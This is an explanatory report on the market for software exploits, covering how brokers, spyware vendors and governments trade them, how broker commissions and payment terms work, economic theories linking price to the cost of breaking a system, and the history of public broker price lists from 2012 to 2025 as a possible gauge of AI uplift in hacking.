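# Exploit broker prices as a measure of how hard hacking is

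## Who buys and sells exploits, and how does a sale work?

An exploit is a working method of breaking into a phone, browser, server or other computer system. Researchers and small firms develop exploits and sell many of them to brokers and surveillance companies. The final users are mostly intelligence agencies, police forces and militaries. Nearly all of this trade is secret, though much of it is legal.

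Exploit prices could also help governments and AI developers measure the AI uplift in hacking, meaning how much AI lowers the cost, time or skill an attack requires. Showing that AI has made hacking cheaper requires knowing what hacking cost before, and the organisations with the best records do not share them. The US government classifies its programmes for developing exploits, as the reporter Nicole Perlroth, who wrote a book on the trade, told Darknet Diaries in 2021. Even a major supplier may know little about such programmes. Mark Dowd co-founded Azimuth Security, which 404 Media's *Behind the Blog* describes as probably the most important hacking firm that many people had never heard of. He said in Security Cryptography Whatever's *Zero Day Markets with Mark Dowd* (2024) that he had only a limited view of what governments build internally. Published exploits are an incomplete guide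 to cost because they often work only on the few phones they were tested on. According to Dowd, making an exploit work reliably across many devices is often most of the work.

This report examines whether market prices can supply a third source of knowledge about how hard hacking is, beside classified records and open research. A government that pays a million dollars for a way into a phone presumably had no much cheaper way to get in. If the price of the same thing fell after capable AI tools arrived, that would be some evidence that the work had become easier. A list price is the most a broker publicly says it will pay for a type of exploit, a sale price is what a buyer paid in a completed deal, and production cost is the average cost of producing one working exploit, including failed attempts. AI uplift concerns production cost, which nobody publishes. Sale prices are also scarce, and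 *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) treats direct government payments as something outsiders can only infer.

### The terms, with an invented phone

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. For example, a phone's messaging app might open every incoming photo to draw a preview, and reserve memory based on the size listed in the photo file without checking that the size is correct. The missing check is a vulnerability because a photo larger than its listed size would spill into neighbouring memory. An exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability to gain some form of control. Here, it would be a photo built so that the spilled data makes the app run the attacker's instructions.

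A flaw is a zero-day as long as the maker does not know about it and so has not patched it. The trade also uses the word for an exploit that relies on such a flaw. When the maker publishes a patch, the flaw becomes an n-day, publicly known but still exploitable on every phone whose owner has not updated. It keeps some of its value. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market* describes criminals selling exploits for months or even several years after a patch.

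The photo alone does not achieve much, because phones run each app in a sandbox, a compartment that keeps the app away from the rest of the system. The attacker needs a second exploit to escape the sandbox and take over the core of the operating system, and perhaps a third to survive a restart. Exploits combined in this way, to take a device from first contact to full control, are called an exploit chain. This chain is zero-click, meaning the victim doesn't have to do anything, because the app opens the photo by itself. Dowd valued such a chain significantly above one delivered through a browser, where the attacker must first bring the victim to a web page.

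Suppose the maker now rewrites the photo reader in a programming language that checks every use of memory. An ordinary patch would have closed one flaw, but the rewrite makes a whole class of flaws difficult to exploit, including flaws nobody has found yet. This kind of design change is called hardening. In a sale, exclusivity is the seller's promise not to sell the exploit to anyone else or report the flaw.

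### The parties

Many exploits start with independent researchers. Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer who sold to the Italian surveillance company Hacking Team, is one of the few whose sales are public. An intruder leaked the company's e-mails in 2015, and Tsyrklevich (2015), in *Hacking Team*, used them to reconstruct its purchases. Searching for exploits is risky. Maor Shwartz, who ran the brokerage Q-recon, warned in his Black Hat conference talk, *Selling 0-days to governments and offensive security companies* (Shwartz, 2019), that an employer can hire many researchers, spend millions and find nothing.

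Specialist firms employ teams of such researchers. Azimuth and a similar firm, Linchpin Labs, eventually became Trenchant, the exploit-development subsidiary of the US defence contractor L3Harris, according to Risky Business' *Peter Williams, ex-ASD, pleads guilty to selling eight exploits to Russia*.

A broker is a firm or person that buys exploits, or arranges their sale, without running the hacking operations. Some brokers match a seller with a buyer for a fee, while others buy the exploit and resell it. The broker Zerodium became known for publishing a price list, and Crowdfense, another broker, has advertised multimillion-dollar offers for full phone chains. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, specialises in buying and selling zero-days.

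Spyware vendors buy exploits and build them into finished surveillance products, which they sell to governments. Hacking Team was one such vendor. Another is NSO Group, an Israeli company whose Pegasus product has gone to many government clients. Resellers repackage whole products for local customers, often with training and technical support. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), an Atlantic Council study based on interviews with people in the trade, distinguishes resellers from brokers, who more often handle single components.

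A single country can have many government buyers. The United States has about 17 intelligence agencies, and Dowd said a seller could often sell the same exploit to several of them, because agencies do not like to reveal their methods even to friendly agencies. States without a strong hacking programme of their own depend more on the market.

Software makers pay bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting a flaw so that it can be fixed. Each fix can make useless an exploit that someone else is trying to sell. Perlroth thought software makers would never match government prices and would not want to, because very high bounties would tempt their own security engineers to leave and hunt for flaws from outside.

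### From introduction to maintenance

Exploits are awkward to sell because they are information. A buyer cannot judge an exploit without seeing it work, and a seller who explains too much has given it away. *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) described features of the market that made it particularly hard for a researcher to earn a legitimate income. Most of the customs that have developed since then are ways of coping with the difficulty of selling exploits.

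People interviewed by Roberts and colleagues described a trade that relies on existing contacts, references and word of mouth. According to Ellis's paraphrase of a later interview, Dowd's firm did almost no sales outreach for most of its time as an independent company, and took new customers only when trusted existing ones introduced them. Researchers without such contacts can write to a buyer directly, as Toropov did to Hacking Team in 2013, or meet buyers at conferences. At a hacking conference in Buenos Aires, Perlroth saw people who appeared to be government representatives crowd around speakers who had just demonstrated an exploit. The organiser said they wanted to hear about the work the speakers were not going to show on stage. Shwartz estimates that a researcher without a broker can reach about five potential clients, who will usually learn the researcher's identity and may underpay.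 A broker offers anonymity, knows the wider market and negotiates on the researcher's behalf.

Next the two sides agree on a specification, which states which software versions the exploit works on, what control it gives, how often it succeeds, how long it takes and which protections it gets past. For the invented chain, it might specify success 95 times in 100 on two named phone models, within three seconds and with nothing visible on the screen. Dowd lists questions that buyers ask, such as which manufacturers' phones the exploit covers, whether the operator can identify the model before attacking, and what happens if the guess is wrong, including whether the phone freezes for five minutes. Depending on the answers, two exploits that fit the same one-line description can differ enormously in value.

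The Hacking Team e-mails include a dispute over what an exploit's specification covered. In 2014 the company agreed to buy an exploit for Adobe Reader through the American broker Netragard, but found in testing that it failed on 64-bit Windows 8.1. Netragard replied that the specification had never included Windows 8.1. The developer offered to add support for it for another $30,000, and Hacking Team seems to have declined.

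Buyers test an exploit before paying for it. Shwartz says the testing period is usually 14 days, with up to seven more if the client has questions, and the client may reject an exploit that does not meet its specification. Toropov's first sale allowed three days. Hacking Team offered to fly him to Milan to watch, but he let the company test the exploit without him. Testing is risky for the seller because the buyer has a working copy and has paid nothing. Shwartz told researchers that advance payment does not exist in this trade. The seller's main protection is the buyer's wish to keep doing business in a small circle where people talk to each other.

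The contract also settles whether the sale is exclusive. An exclusive buyer acquires all rights to the exploit, while a non-exclusive buyer gets a licence that the seller can also grant to others. The price difference varies widely. Tsyrklevich found that Toropov asked about three times as much for exclusive rights, while another broker, Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, quoted $105,000 exclusive and $84,000 non-exclusive for a Firefox exploit. A seller needs about three non-exclusive customers to match one exclusive sale at Toropov's ratio, but two are more than enough at the Firefox ratio. A single non-exclusive price can be well below what the exploit earns in total. Dowd expects intelligence agencies to insist on exclusivity more often, because exploits now cost more and don't last as long, and because one careless customer can expose an exploit that several others have paid for.

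Payment in instalments deals with the risk that the maker patches the flaw soon after the sale. Netragard's contract with Hacking Team's American representative made exploits of up to $40,000 payable in one sum after a month. It split larger amounts 50/25/25 and reduced the total if a patch arrived before the last payment. Shwartz likewise describes full payment on successful testing for deals usually below $100,000, and shared risk above that. (Ellis puts the later payments at three to six months, a figure that is not in Shwartz's slides.)

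The effect on the price is easy to work out. Suppose the invented chain sells for $1 million, with half due after testing and a quarter at the end of each of the next two months, provided no patch has appeared. If the chance of a patch is 10 percent in each month, the seller can expect

$500,000 + 0.9 × $250,000 + 0.9² × $250,000 = $927,500.

The agreed price is therefore a maximum. Sellers also sometimes bear the risk by promising a replacement. Toropov sold Hacking Team an exploit for $39,000, and when a patch made it useless within a month, he supplied another for free.

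Maintenance is the last step, and it can go on for years. A software update may leave an exploit untouched, break a few details or force its developers to rewrite it. The contract determines what the seller must repair. Dowd's rule of thumb is that coping with a modest new defence in the same component counts as maintenance, while getting past an entirely new layer of protection is a separate research project. Some vendors sell a single exploit with a fixed maintenance term. Others sell a subscription to a result, such as continued access through a given browser, and replace the exploit when necessary. Dowd also cited the work of maintenance as a reason agencies do not hoard dozens of exploits for the same program. Maintenance also makes prices harder to compare, since one million-dollar deal may include two years of engineering and another none.

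### What the broker takes

Two brokers have disclosed their commissions. According to Shwartz's own slides, Q-recon adds a fee to the initial price, 17 percent for companies and 15 percent for governments. Greenberg (2012) interviewed the other broker, a Bangkok-based man known as "the grugq", for the Forbes article *Shopping For Zero-Days*. He had just arranged the sale of an exploit for Apple's iOS to a US government contractor for $250,000. His 15 percent commission came out of that sum, which would leave the developer $212,500.

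The two men calculated fees from different bases. The grugq's 15 percent is a share of what the buyer pays. The other two fees, 17 and 15 percent, are added to the seller's price, which makes them 14.5 and 13 percent of what the buyer pays. In all three cases, the seller keeps between 85 and 87 percent of the buyer's money.

Both disclosures are brokers' own statements, and the older one met with doubt. The security writer Bruce Schneier at first distrusted the Forbes story in *Buying Exploits on the Grey Market* (Schneier, 2012), but within weeks he accepted both the story and its price list in *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security*. Later testimony is also consistent with the disclosures. People with industry experience told Roberts and colleagues that each broker in a chain adds 10 to 15 percent to the price. Three brokers in a row would then raise it by 33 to 52 percent,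 so the number of brokers can matter more than any one broker's rate.

None of these figures applies to brokers that buy exploits and resell them. These brokers earn the difference between what they pay and what they charge, can sell a non-exclusive exploit several times, and have no reason to reveal their margins. Roberts and colleagues could not establish how far the public prices of a firm like Zerodium reflect a markup.

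### Four different goods

People who quote "the price of an iPhone exploit" may mean quite different purchases. Ellis distinguishes four things that have a price, and the invented phone provides an example of each.

| What the buyer gets | In the invented example | Usual buyers |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw | The knowledge that the app never checks a photo's size | Software makers, through bug bounties |
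| A partial exploit | The photo that takes over the app, or the code that escapes the sandbox | Brokers, and anyone assembling a chain |
| A full chain | Everything from the photo's arrival to control of the phone, tested together | Governments and spyware vendors |
| Access to a target | One person's messages, photos and location | Agencies that want the information and not the tools |

These categories overlap somewhat. Makers sometimes pay for more than a bare flaw, and Apple's bounty programme now offers up to $2 million for a full chain. Shwartz also divides partial exploits into those that do one complete job, such as taking over a browser, and smaller components that only leak a piece of memory or get past one defence. A chain usually costs more than a collection of separate parts because the parts seldom fit together. Exploits are fragile, and Dowd said that joining a remote exploit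 to somebody else's sandbox escape often takes a lot of engineering.

Access differs most from the others. *Countering cyber proliferation* (DeSombre, Shires and colleagues, 2021) describes an industry that sells access as a service, so the client need not know how the intrusion works. Ellis reports that, according to a US indictment of March 2025, the Chinese contractor i-Soon charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each e-mail account it broke into. These prices cannot be compared with the price of a phone chain. An intruder may need only a stolen password to get into an e-mail account, and i-Soon's price covered a single account, whereas the buyer of a chain can use it against many phones until a patch arrives.

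The four goods also compete with one another. Dowd's customers buy exploits to get a result, usually some particular data. As full chains become more expensive, he expects some buyers to ask whether a partial exploit that copies a single file would do instead of access to the whole device.

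## Why might a price show how hard a system is to break into?

The idea of measuring security by market price dates from the early 2000s. Buyers could not tell secure software from insecure, so makers gained little by improving security, and computer scientists wanted a measure that buyers could understand. Some standards, such as those for card terminals in shops, already specified a minimum cost for breaking into a system. *Information Security Economics*, a survey by Anderson and Moore, credits Jean Camp and Catherine Wolfram with suggesting in 2000 that markets might do this better than central planning.

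*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed rating a system by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. Schechter took the idea from cryptographers, who estimate what an adversary would spend to break a cipher with the cheapest equipment and the best known methods. A system that costs at least $1,000 to break can protect $100 from a thief, unless the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts. According to a paper quoted in Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006), Schechter's later thesis called this measure the market price of vulnerability. Cost to break is the expected cost for whoever can do the work most cheaply, whereas production cost is an average over a team's successes and failures.

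### Sales and unclaimed offers

The price paid for an exploit sets an upper limit on how hard a system is to break into. If a company pays $100,000 for a working exploit against a rival's product, Schechter reasoned, a criminal could have bought the same exploit from the same person at the same price. Breaking into the product therefore costs at most $100,000, and probably less, since the seller presumably expected to make a profit.

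An offer that nobody takes sets a lower limit on the price of a flaw. Suppose a company promises $100,000 for every new flaw reported in its product, and fixes each one until the reports stop. Anyone who expected to find another flaw for less than $100,000 would have a reason to try, so the lack of reports suggests that no willing seller can deliver one for that price. The security company RSA made an early offer of this kind, promising up to $200,000 for breaking the keys of its encryption system.

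A broker's price list does not show which offers sellers accepted. If a broker offers $2 million for a phone exploit chain and somebody sells one at that price, the seller probably expected to spend less than $2 million. If capable teams saw the offer and all turned it down, the work probably costs more than that. The broker may also offer less than the list price for a particular chain.

Schechter's lower limit applies only if the buyer pays for every unique flaw, repairs it, and accepts anonymous reports, so that a middleman can buy a flaw cheaply elsewhere and claim the reward. Brokers rarely meet these conditions. A broker can stop buying when its customers have enough exploit chains, and it wants the flaws to stay unrepaired. An unclaimed offer from a broker is therefore weaker evidence of difficulty than an unclaimed reward from the system's maker.

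### Auctions and bets

A maker who sets a fixed reward too high overpays for every flaw. Schechter's remedy was to start low and raise the reward over time. Suppose one tester can find the next flaw for $600 and another can find it for $900. The first tester would like to wait for a higher reward, but once it passes $900, the second can profit by finding and selling the flaw first. The flaw should therefore sell for somewhere between $600 and $900, and the closer the two testers are in skill, the closer the price is to the cost of finding the flaw.

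Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, recognised this as a reverse Dutch auction, in which the price rises until a seller accepts it. In his example, a firm releases a product with a $250 reward for security flaws. After 32 days without a report, the reward stands at $1,018, and the firm advertises that nobody has claimed it. (Ozment gives the increase as a dollar a day, but his totals require a dollar an hour.)

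Treating the market as an auction also showed how price can differ from cost. Testers pay for their searches even when they find nothing, so rewards must cover failed searches to keep testers taking part. Testers in different countries have different costs, and in an auction of this type the tester with the lowest costs may not be the one who sells. An ordinary user may even stumble on a flaw at no cost. One cheap sale may therefore reflect luck, and several sales at a similar price are much better evidence of the cost to break. Ozment added that an unclaimed reward only approximates that cost, because it also has to cover the seller's risk and the trouble of making a deal.

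Two American firms, iDefense and TippingPoint, soon began buying reports of flaws. They protected their own customers and told the software's makers. *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005), from a group that included Schechter, described TippingPoint's arrival as the start of a competitive market. But neither firm published its prices, so they did not produce the data that the theory needed. *Towards a market price for insecurity* (2006), a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, also warned that the firms' rewards for frequent contributors would distort the market.

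In the abstract of his December 2005 talk, *Vulnerability markets*, Rainer Böhme called the existing market "neither structured nor liquid". His paper compared public challenges, auctions, brokers, insurance and exploit derivatives. He judged both derivatives and insurance acceptable, but thought derivatives gave the more timely signal.

An exploit derivative is a tradable bet on whether somebody will find a vulnerability in a program by a set date. Contracts come in pairs, one paying out if somebody does and the other if nobody does. In an example from the security researcher who blogs as sirdarckcat, a reviewer named Mallory thinks a website plug-in is safe and sells a bet for $10 that will pay $100 if somebody finds a bug within a year. A second reviewer, Eve, is more confident and sells the same bet for $5. Ignoring any extra charge for risk, these prices imply that the chance of somebody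 finding a bug is about 10 percent for Mallory and 5 percent for Eve.

A derivative that pays out if an exploit is published has a public price and a public outcome, unlike a broker's deal, but it measures a probability, not a cost. The chance of a published exploit may be low because the program is well built or because few people have examined it. An exploit that a government buys and keeps secret would not trigger a payout. Traders could also profit from false rumours, and somebody has to decide what counts as a valid bug. *A Trading Market to Incentivize Secure Software* later proposed futures contracts on similar questions, including whether developers will fix a known bug. Sale prices remain more direct evidence of how much work an exploit takes.

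### An example with a wide gap

Suppose a team costs $40,000 a month and needs six months for each attempt at a phone chain. An attempt costs $240,000. If 40 percent of attempts succeed, the team needs 2.5 attempts on average, so the production cost is

$240,000 / 0.4 = $600,000.

The actual cost can differ a lot from the $600,000 average. The team has a 40 percent chance of succeeding at the first attempt, for $240,000, and a 22 percent chance of failing three times in a row, in which case the chain will cost at least $960,000. A small firm that could not survive three failures in a row may ask for more than $600,000.

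Now suppose an intelligence agency values access at $250,000 a month and expects the chain to work for 18 months. The chain is worth

$250,000 × 18 = $4.5 million

to the agency. If the agency is the only customer and the two sides agree on a deal before work begins, any price between $600,000 and $4.5 million leaves both better off. A price of $3 million would be five times the production cost. An outsider who saw only the $3 million could conclude that the team probably expected to spend less than that, but not how much less.

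Competition between sellers lowers the price. If a second team can build an equivalent chain for $1 million, the first team can charge only slightly less than $1 million. The price then mostly reflects the second team's cost. Competition between buyers raises the price. If another agency would pay $3 million and the seller will grant only one exclusive licence, the first agency has to offer more than $3 million.

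How much the agency should pay also depends on its alternatives. If informants could supply the same information for $100,000 a month, the chain would save the agency $1.8 million over 18 months, so it should pay no more than that. *What is the right price for a security vulnerability?* argues that governments can pay large sums for exploits because the alternative, human spying, is dangerous, expensive and limited by how many people an agency can train and recruit.

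The upper limit also depends on how long access lasts. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, worked this out for a criminal who uses one exploit on victim after victim. In their simplest model,

value of the exploit = expected profit per theft / chance that a theft exposes the exploit.

If each theft brings an expected $10,000 and carries a 5 percent risk of exposing the exploit, the exploit is worth $200,000. If better monitoring raises the risk to 10 percent, the value falls to $100,000. Similarly, if defenders caught the agency's chain after an average of nine months instead of 18, the chain's value would fall to $2.25 million, although it would be just as hard to build as before.

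Difficulty can also change without changing the price. Suppose hardening halves the team's success rate to 20 percent. Production cost doubles to $1.2 million, but a chain that already sells for $3 million can still sell for that amount. Similarly, AI that made attempts cheaper could lower production cost without lowering the price.

An exploit's price can be lower than its production cost if the seller can sell it more than once. Non-exclusive sales to four agencies at $200,000 each would cover the $600,000 and leave a profit. The price of one copy can therefore mislead as a measure of the cost of breaking in, as it did with the Windows Metafile flaw of December 2005. A Kaspersky analyst reported that two or three Russian groups were selling the same exploit for $4,000, and Financial Cryptography joked that this was the price of the bug, but the groups could sell as many copies as they had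 customers. Ozment pointed out that a tester can also collect a maker's reward and then sell the flaw to criminals until a patch arrives.

A single sale can understate what an exploit chain cost to develop. Once the chain is finished, the team has already spent its money, and a patch could make the work worthless. A team short of cash might then accept $300,000, though it would never have started the project for that amount. A firm that keeps selling below its production cost will eventually run out of money, so regular sales at a given price are better evidence of that cost than a single hurried sale.

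### What the inference assumes

Using prices to measure difficulty requires assuming that sellers compete, the product stays the same, the outcomes of offers are known, and people who can build an exploit are willing to sell it. Each assumption is open to serious objections.

Few teams can build a full exploit chain for a phone. Newcomers must first learn the product, which gives established teams an advantage, and sellers could agree to hold back until prices rise. To counter collusion, Ozment proposed keeping the number of testers secret, so that no group could be sure it had no rivals. Weak competition among sellers raises prices above cost, so a sale price is still an upper limit on the cost, though a loose one. The shortage of skilled people is also part of the difficulty for a buyer who would otherwise have to hire them. But we can't tell from this argument whether a price rose because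 the work became harder or because a rival team left the market.

The exploit being priced also changes over time, because this year's phone has different defences from last year's and buyers may ask for greater reliability or more supported models. Even unchanged software can appear to become easier to break. Ozment noted that makers often receive a flurry of bug reports after a release, because customers use the product in settings that the testers never tried. The best way to deal with these changes is to use a detailed specification, so that the exploits compared do the same job on the same version. A price that follows the current phone suits someone asking how hard that phone is to break into, but an observer who wants to isolate the effect of better hacking tools would have to hold the phone's defences constant.

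Outsiders rarely learn whether anyone accepted an offer, and they hear even less about failed attempts. A public auction could supply some of the missing information. *Bug Brokers* (Vaas, 2007) reported the launch of WabiSabiLabi, a Swiss auction site where researchers could sell zero-days. Security researchers liked the idea of a fair market price but complained that they could not tell who was running the site. Leaked e-mails and court records are a partial substitute because they reveal completed deals. Those deals set upper limits on difficulty, but the records seldom show which offers capable teams ignored.

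The assumption that people who find flaws will sell them is the weakest of the four. Some people report flaws to makers for free, for the reputation or because they enjoy the work. Others fear legal trouble, and Shostack + Friends' *Economics of Vulnerabilities* (2006) says that legal threats and uncertainty would probably make price data hard to use. Dailydave's mailing-list post *software security, disclosure, and bug bounties* quotes a proposal for the US government to offer ten times what any other buyer would and publish what it bought. Some sellers would still refuse to deal with Americans, according to the proposal.

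Schechter replied that anonymous sales let a middleman buy from a reluctant seller and resell to the buyer that the seller avoids. The tenfold proposal relied instead on very high pay drawing more people into the work. Both replies have some force, but neither applies to people who refuse to sell to anyone. An offer can also go unclaimed because capable people have better-paid work. The team in the example needs an average of 15 months to produce a chain. If other work would bring in $100,000 a month, the team will want $1.5 million for the chain, and an offer of $1 million will go unclaimed even though producing the chain costs only $600,000.

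Higher rewards can draw researchers to easier targets. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bounty programs could swat more bugs with better tools* reports that Dan Geer of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm affiliated with the CIA, argued that the United States should pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for any vulnerability. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in bug bounties, objected that researchers would go after easy flaws in newer, less-examined products. Under such a scheme, an offer for an older, widely used product might go unclaimed only because researchers could earn money more easily elsewhere.

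### Five influences on one price

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, put the main objection in a compact form. They treat the price of a security product, from a bare report to a proof that a flaw matters, as

price = f(usefulness, scarcity, exclusivity, legal risk, substitutes).

Usefulness is what the product is worth to the buyer, such as the agency's $250,000 a month. Scarcity rises when few sellers can supply the product. Exclusivity includes practical requirements such as reliability and stealth, and legal risk includes the risk of disclosure. Substitutes are other ways to reach the same goal, and attackers have many, including stolen passwords, bribed insiders and flaws that are already public. The paper models production cost separately from these factors, stage by stage. Cost limits how many exploits reach the market, but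 in the paper's account it does not determine the price by itself.

The function has no weights, so nobody can use it to calculate how much of a price is due to difficulty. It is more useful as a list of rival explanations for a price change. If the price of a phone exploit chain doubles, phones may have become harder to hack, making chains scarcer. But buyers may also have found more valuable information on phones or begun to insist on exclusive rights, or new laws may have made sellers more cautious. A price change is good evidence about difficulty only if the other influences stayed roughly constant or pushed the price the other way.

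Rising broker prices do not necessarily mean that individual flaws are getting harder to find. *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, by the AI security company AISLE, notes that top broker prices kept rising while automated tools for finding flaws improved, and concludes that discovery is not becoming a commodity. But those prices are offers, and AISLE's figures do not show who accepted them. As Pesoli and colleagues stress, the offers are also for exclusive, working access, not for discovery alone. If new defences made it harder to combine flaws into a working chain, full chains could become more expensive even as individual flaws became cheap to find.

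## What have brokers publicly offered, and how have the offers changed?

Brokers have published price lists only since 2015. Before then, as Fortune (2016) noted, they worked quietly and kept their prices private, so the first widely read prices came from a journalist. In March 2012, Greenberg published a chart in Forbes that listed exploits for iOS, the iPhone's operating system, at $100,000 to $250,000, exploits for Android at $30,000 to $60,000, and exploits for the document viewer Adobe Reader at $5,000 to $30,000. *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (2022) repeats these figures but warns that many of the most valuable sales probably happen in more secretive places.

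The Forbes figures were estimates of the going rate, and nobody had promised to pay them. According to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), they assumed that the sale was exclusive, the target was up to date and nobody reported the flaw to its maker. This unsigned compilation is useful for finding prices but sometimes conflicts with reports from the time.

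### The published lists

Chaouki Bekrar, the founder of the exploit company Vupen, set up Zerodium in July 2015, SecurityWeek reported. Vupen had developed and sold its own exploits, while Zerodium also bought them from outsiders. In September, Zerodium announced a temporary bounty of up to $1 million for hacking iOS 9. The company said one team won with a chain of exploits that took over the phone remotely and survived a restart. Zerodium published its first full price list in November, with a top price of $500,000 for iOS, according to SecurityWeek. It offered up to $80,000 for Chrome exploits and up to $100,000 for Android exploits, according to Security Affairs' *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods*. In August 2016, a rival, Exodus Intelligence, was offering the same $500,000 for iOS.

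Zerodium tripled its iOS offer to $1.5 million in September 2016 but raised other prices much less. HotHardware's *Exploit Broker Offers A Whopping $1.5 Million In iOS 10 Bug Bounties* listed increases from $50,000 to $80,000 for Safari on a Mac, and from $40,000 to $50,000 for OpenSSL or PHP, which many web servers run. In August 2017 the company added offers of up to $500,000 for messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers offered up to $500,000 for WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram zero-day exploits*.

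Two more increases came in 2019. *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising* (Schneier on Security, 2019) reports that in January Zerodium raised its top iOS offer from $1.5 million to $2 million and doubled its offer for WhatsApp and iMessage to $1 million. In September it offered $2.5 million for Android, putting Android above the iPhone for the first time. CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, wrote that the comparable iPhone offer had dropped by $500,000 to $2 million, although the top iPhone offer had already been $2 million in January.

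Crowdfense, based in the United Arab Emirates, entered the market in 2018 with a $10 million budget and an offer of up to $3 million for exploits against iOS, Android, macOS or Windows. Apple World Today called this the highest public price for such tools. Cyber Defense Magazine's *Vulnerability research hub Crowdfense is willing to pay $3 Million* reported that the company raised the budget to $15 million in 2019 and kept the same top price. In April 2024 the budget rose to $30 million. The new price list offered $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone chain, and SecurityWeek quoted the company's overall range as $10,000 to $9 million. The $9 million was for a zero-click chain delivered by text or picture message.

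The highest offers have come from newer companies. In September 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero advertised up to $20 million for full iOS or Android exploit chains, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits*. The compilation puts Operation Zero's earlier offers at no more than $200,000, so this would be a hundredfold increase. In August 2025 a start-up called Advanced Security Solutions also offered $20 million, for tools that could hack any smartphone.

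Chinese buyers once advertised too. In 2020, the Nvwa Project widened the list of targets for which it sought exploits and promised generous bonuses. Trend Micro's *Edge Under Siege*, which surveyed public price lists in early 2026, used an archived copy of Nvwa's website from February 2025 and found that it offered much less for exploits for network equipment than for exploits for the devices people use directly. The site has since closed, and Trend Micro says that recent regulation in China has hidden most such programmes from public view.

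The table gives the highest price on each list for five kinds of target. A dash means the sources named in that row give no price.

| List | iPhone | Android | Browser | Messaging app | Server software | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbes chart, March 2012 (estimates) | $250,000 | $60,000 | $200,000 (Chrome or Internet Explorer) | – | – | *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web*; *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* |
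| Zerodium, November 2015 | $500,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 (Chrome) | – | $40,000 (OpenSSL or PHP) | SecurityWeek; Security Affairs; HotHardware |
| Zerodium, September 2016 | $1.5 million | $200,000 | $80,000 (Safari or Edge) | – | $50,000 (OpenSSL or PHP) | SecurityWeek; HotHardware |
| Zerodium, August 2017 | $1.5 million | – | – | $500,000 | – | IBTimes UK |
| Crowdfense, 2018 | $3 million | $3 million | – | – | – | Apple World Today |
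| Zerodium, January 2019 | $2 million | – | – | $1 million | – | Schneier on Security |
| Crowdfense, 2019 | $3 million | $3 million | – | – | – | Cyber Defense Magazine |
| Zerodium, September 2019 | $2 million | $2.5 million | – | $1.5 million | – | CERT-EU |
| Zerodium, last known list | $2 million | $2.5 million | $500,000 (Chrome) | $1.5 million | $500,000 (Apache, IIS or Nginx) | Trend Micro |
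| Operation Zero, September 2023 | $20 million | $20 million | – | – | – | SecurityWeek |
| Crowdfense, April 2024 | $7 million | $5 million | $3.5 million (Safari) | $5 million | $500,000 (Apache or IIS) | Pesoli and colleagues; Trend Micro |
| Operation Zero, March 2025 | – | – | – | $4 million (Telegram) | – | *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* |
| Advanced Security Solutions, August 2025 | $20 million (any smartphone) | $20 million (any smartphone) | – | – | – | TechCrunch |

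Some of the steepest increases were for products other than phones. In September 2016 Zerodium offered up to $10,000 for an exploit against WordPress, a program that runs many websites. Trend Micro's survey lists a Crowdfense offer of $500,000, fifty times as much. For Microsoft Word and Excel, Zerodium offered $40,000 and Crowdfense $500,000. Crowdfense offers less for network equipment, up to $100,000 for firewalls and routers from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet and $50,000 for home routers. Its top offer for an iPhone chain is 70 times its top offer for a Cisco device.

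### Which programmes remain

Crowdfense still had a public price list in early 2026, but it is less clear whether Zerodium was still in business. Trend Micro treats Zerodium as a historical reference and gives only its "last known" prices, while *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*, compiled in the same month, describes it as still operating. Neither gives a date or reason for any closure. Zerodium's last known phone prices match those of September 2019, so its standing offers had apparently stopped rising well before its public list disappeared.

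Operation Zero kept making offers after its $20 million announcement, including the Telegram prices of March 2025. The compilation also lists a cut in the company's phone offer to $2.5 million in August 2025. However, the TechCrunch article cited for this cut is the one whose headline is about the $20 million start-up, so the cut needs better support. The US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero in February 2026. The sanctions generally bar Americans from dealing with the company, but it may still be buying from others.

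### How fast have iPhone offers risen?

The top iPhone offer was $500,000 on Zerodium's list of November 2015 and $7 million on Crowdfense's list of April 2024. The second figure is 14 times the first, and the lists are 101 months apart, so the annual growth rate was

14^(12/101) − 1 = 0.37, or about 37 percent.

Some of this increase is inflation. US consumer prices rose by about 32 percent over the same period, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics index, so $500,000 in 2015 was worth about $660,000 in 2024 dollars. The real increase was a little under elevenfold, or about 32 percent a year.

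A bigger problem is that the two lists are for different products. Zerodium's 2015 bounty was for a remote jailbreak, an exploit chain that removes a phone's built-in restrictions from a distance. The chain that won it that autumn worked through the browser, so the victim had to open a web page. Crowdfense's $7 million is for a zero-click chain, which requires no action from the victim.

Zerodium began to price zero-click and one-click chains separately in August 2017. IBTimes UK reported that the company would pay $1.5 million only for a zero-click chain that survived a restart, and $1 million if the user had to do something. Bekrar described the new condition as "a bit harder but feasible." The top offer stayed the same, but the price for a one-click chain fell by a third and did not return to $1.5 million until January 2019.

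Crowdfense's list has a closer match for the 2015 product. Crowdfense offers up to $3.5 million for a phone chain that starts in Safari, needs one click, escapes the browser's sandbox and gains higher privileges on the device. When the victim has to click in both cases, the increase since 2015 is sevenfold, or 26 percent a year, rather than fourteenfold.

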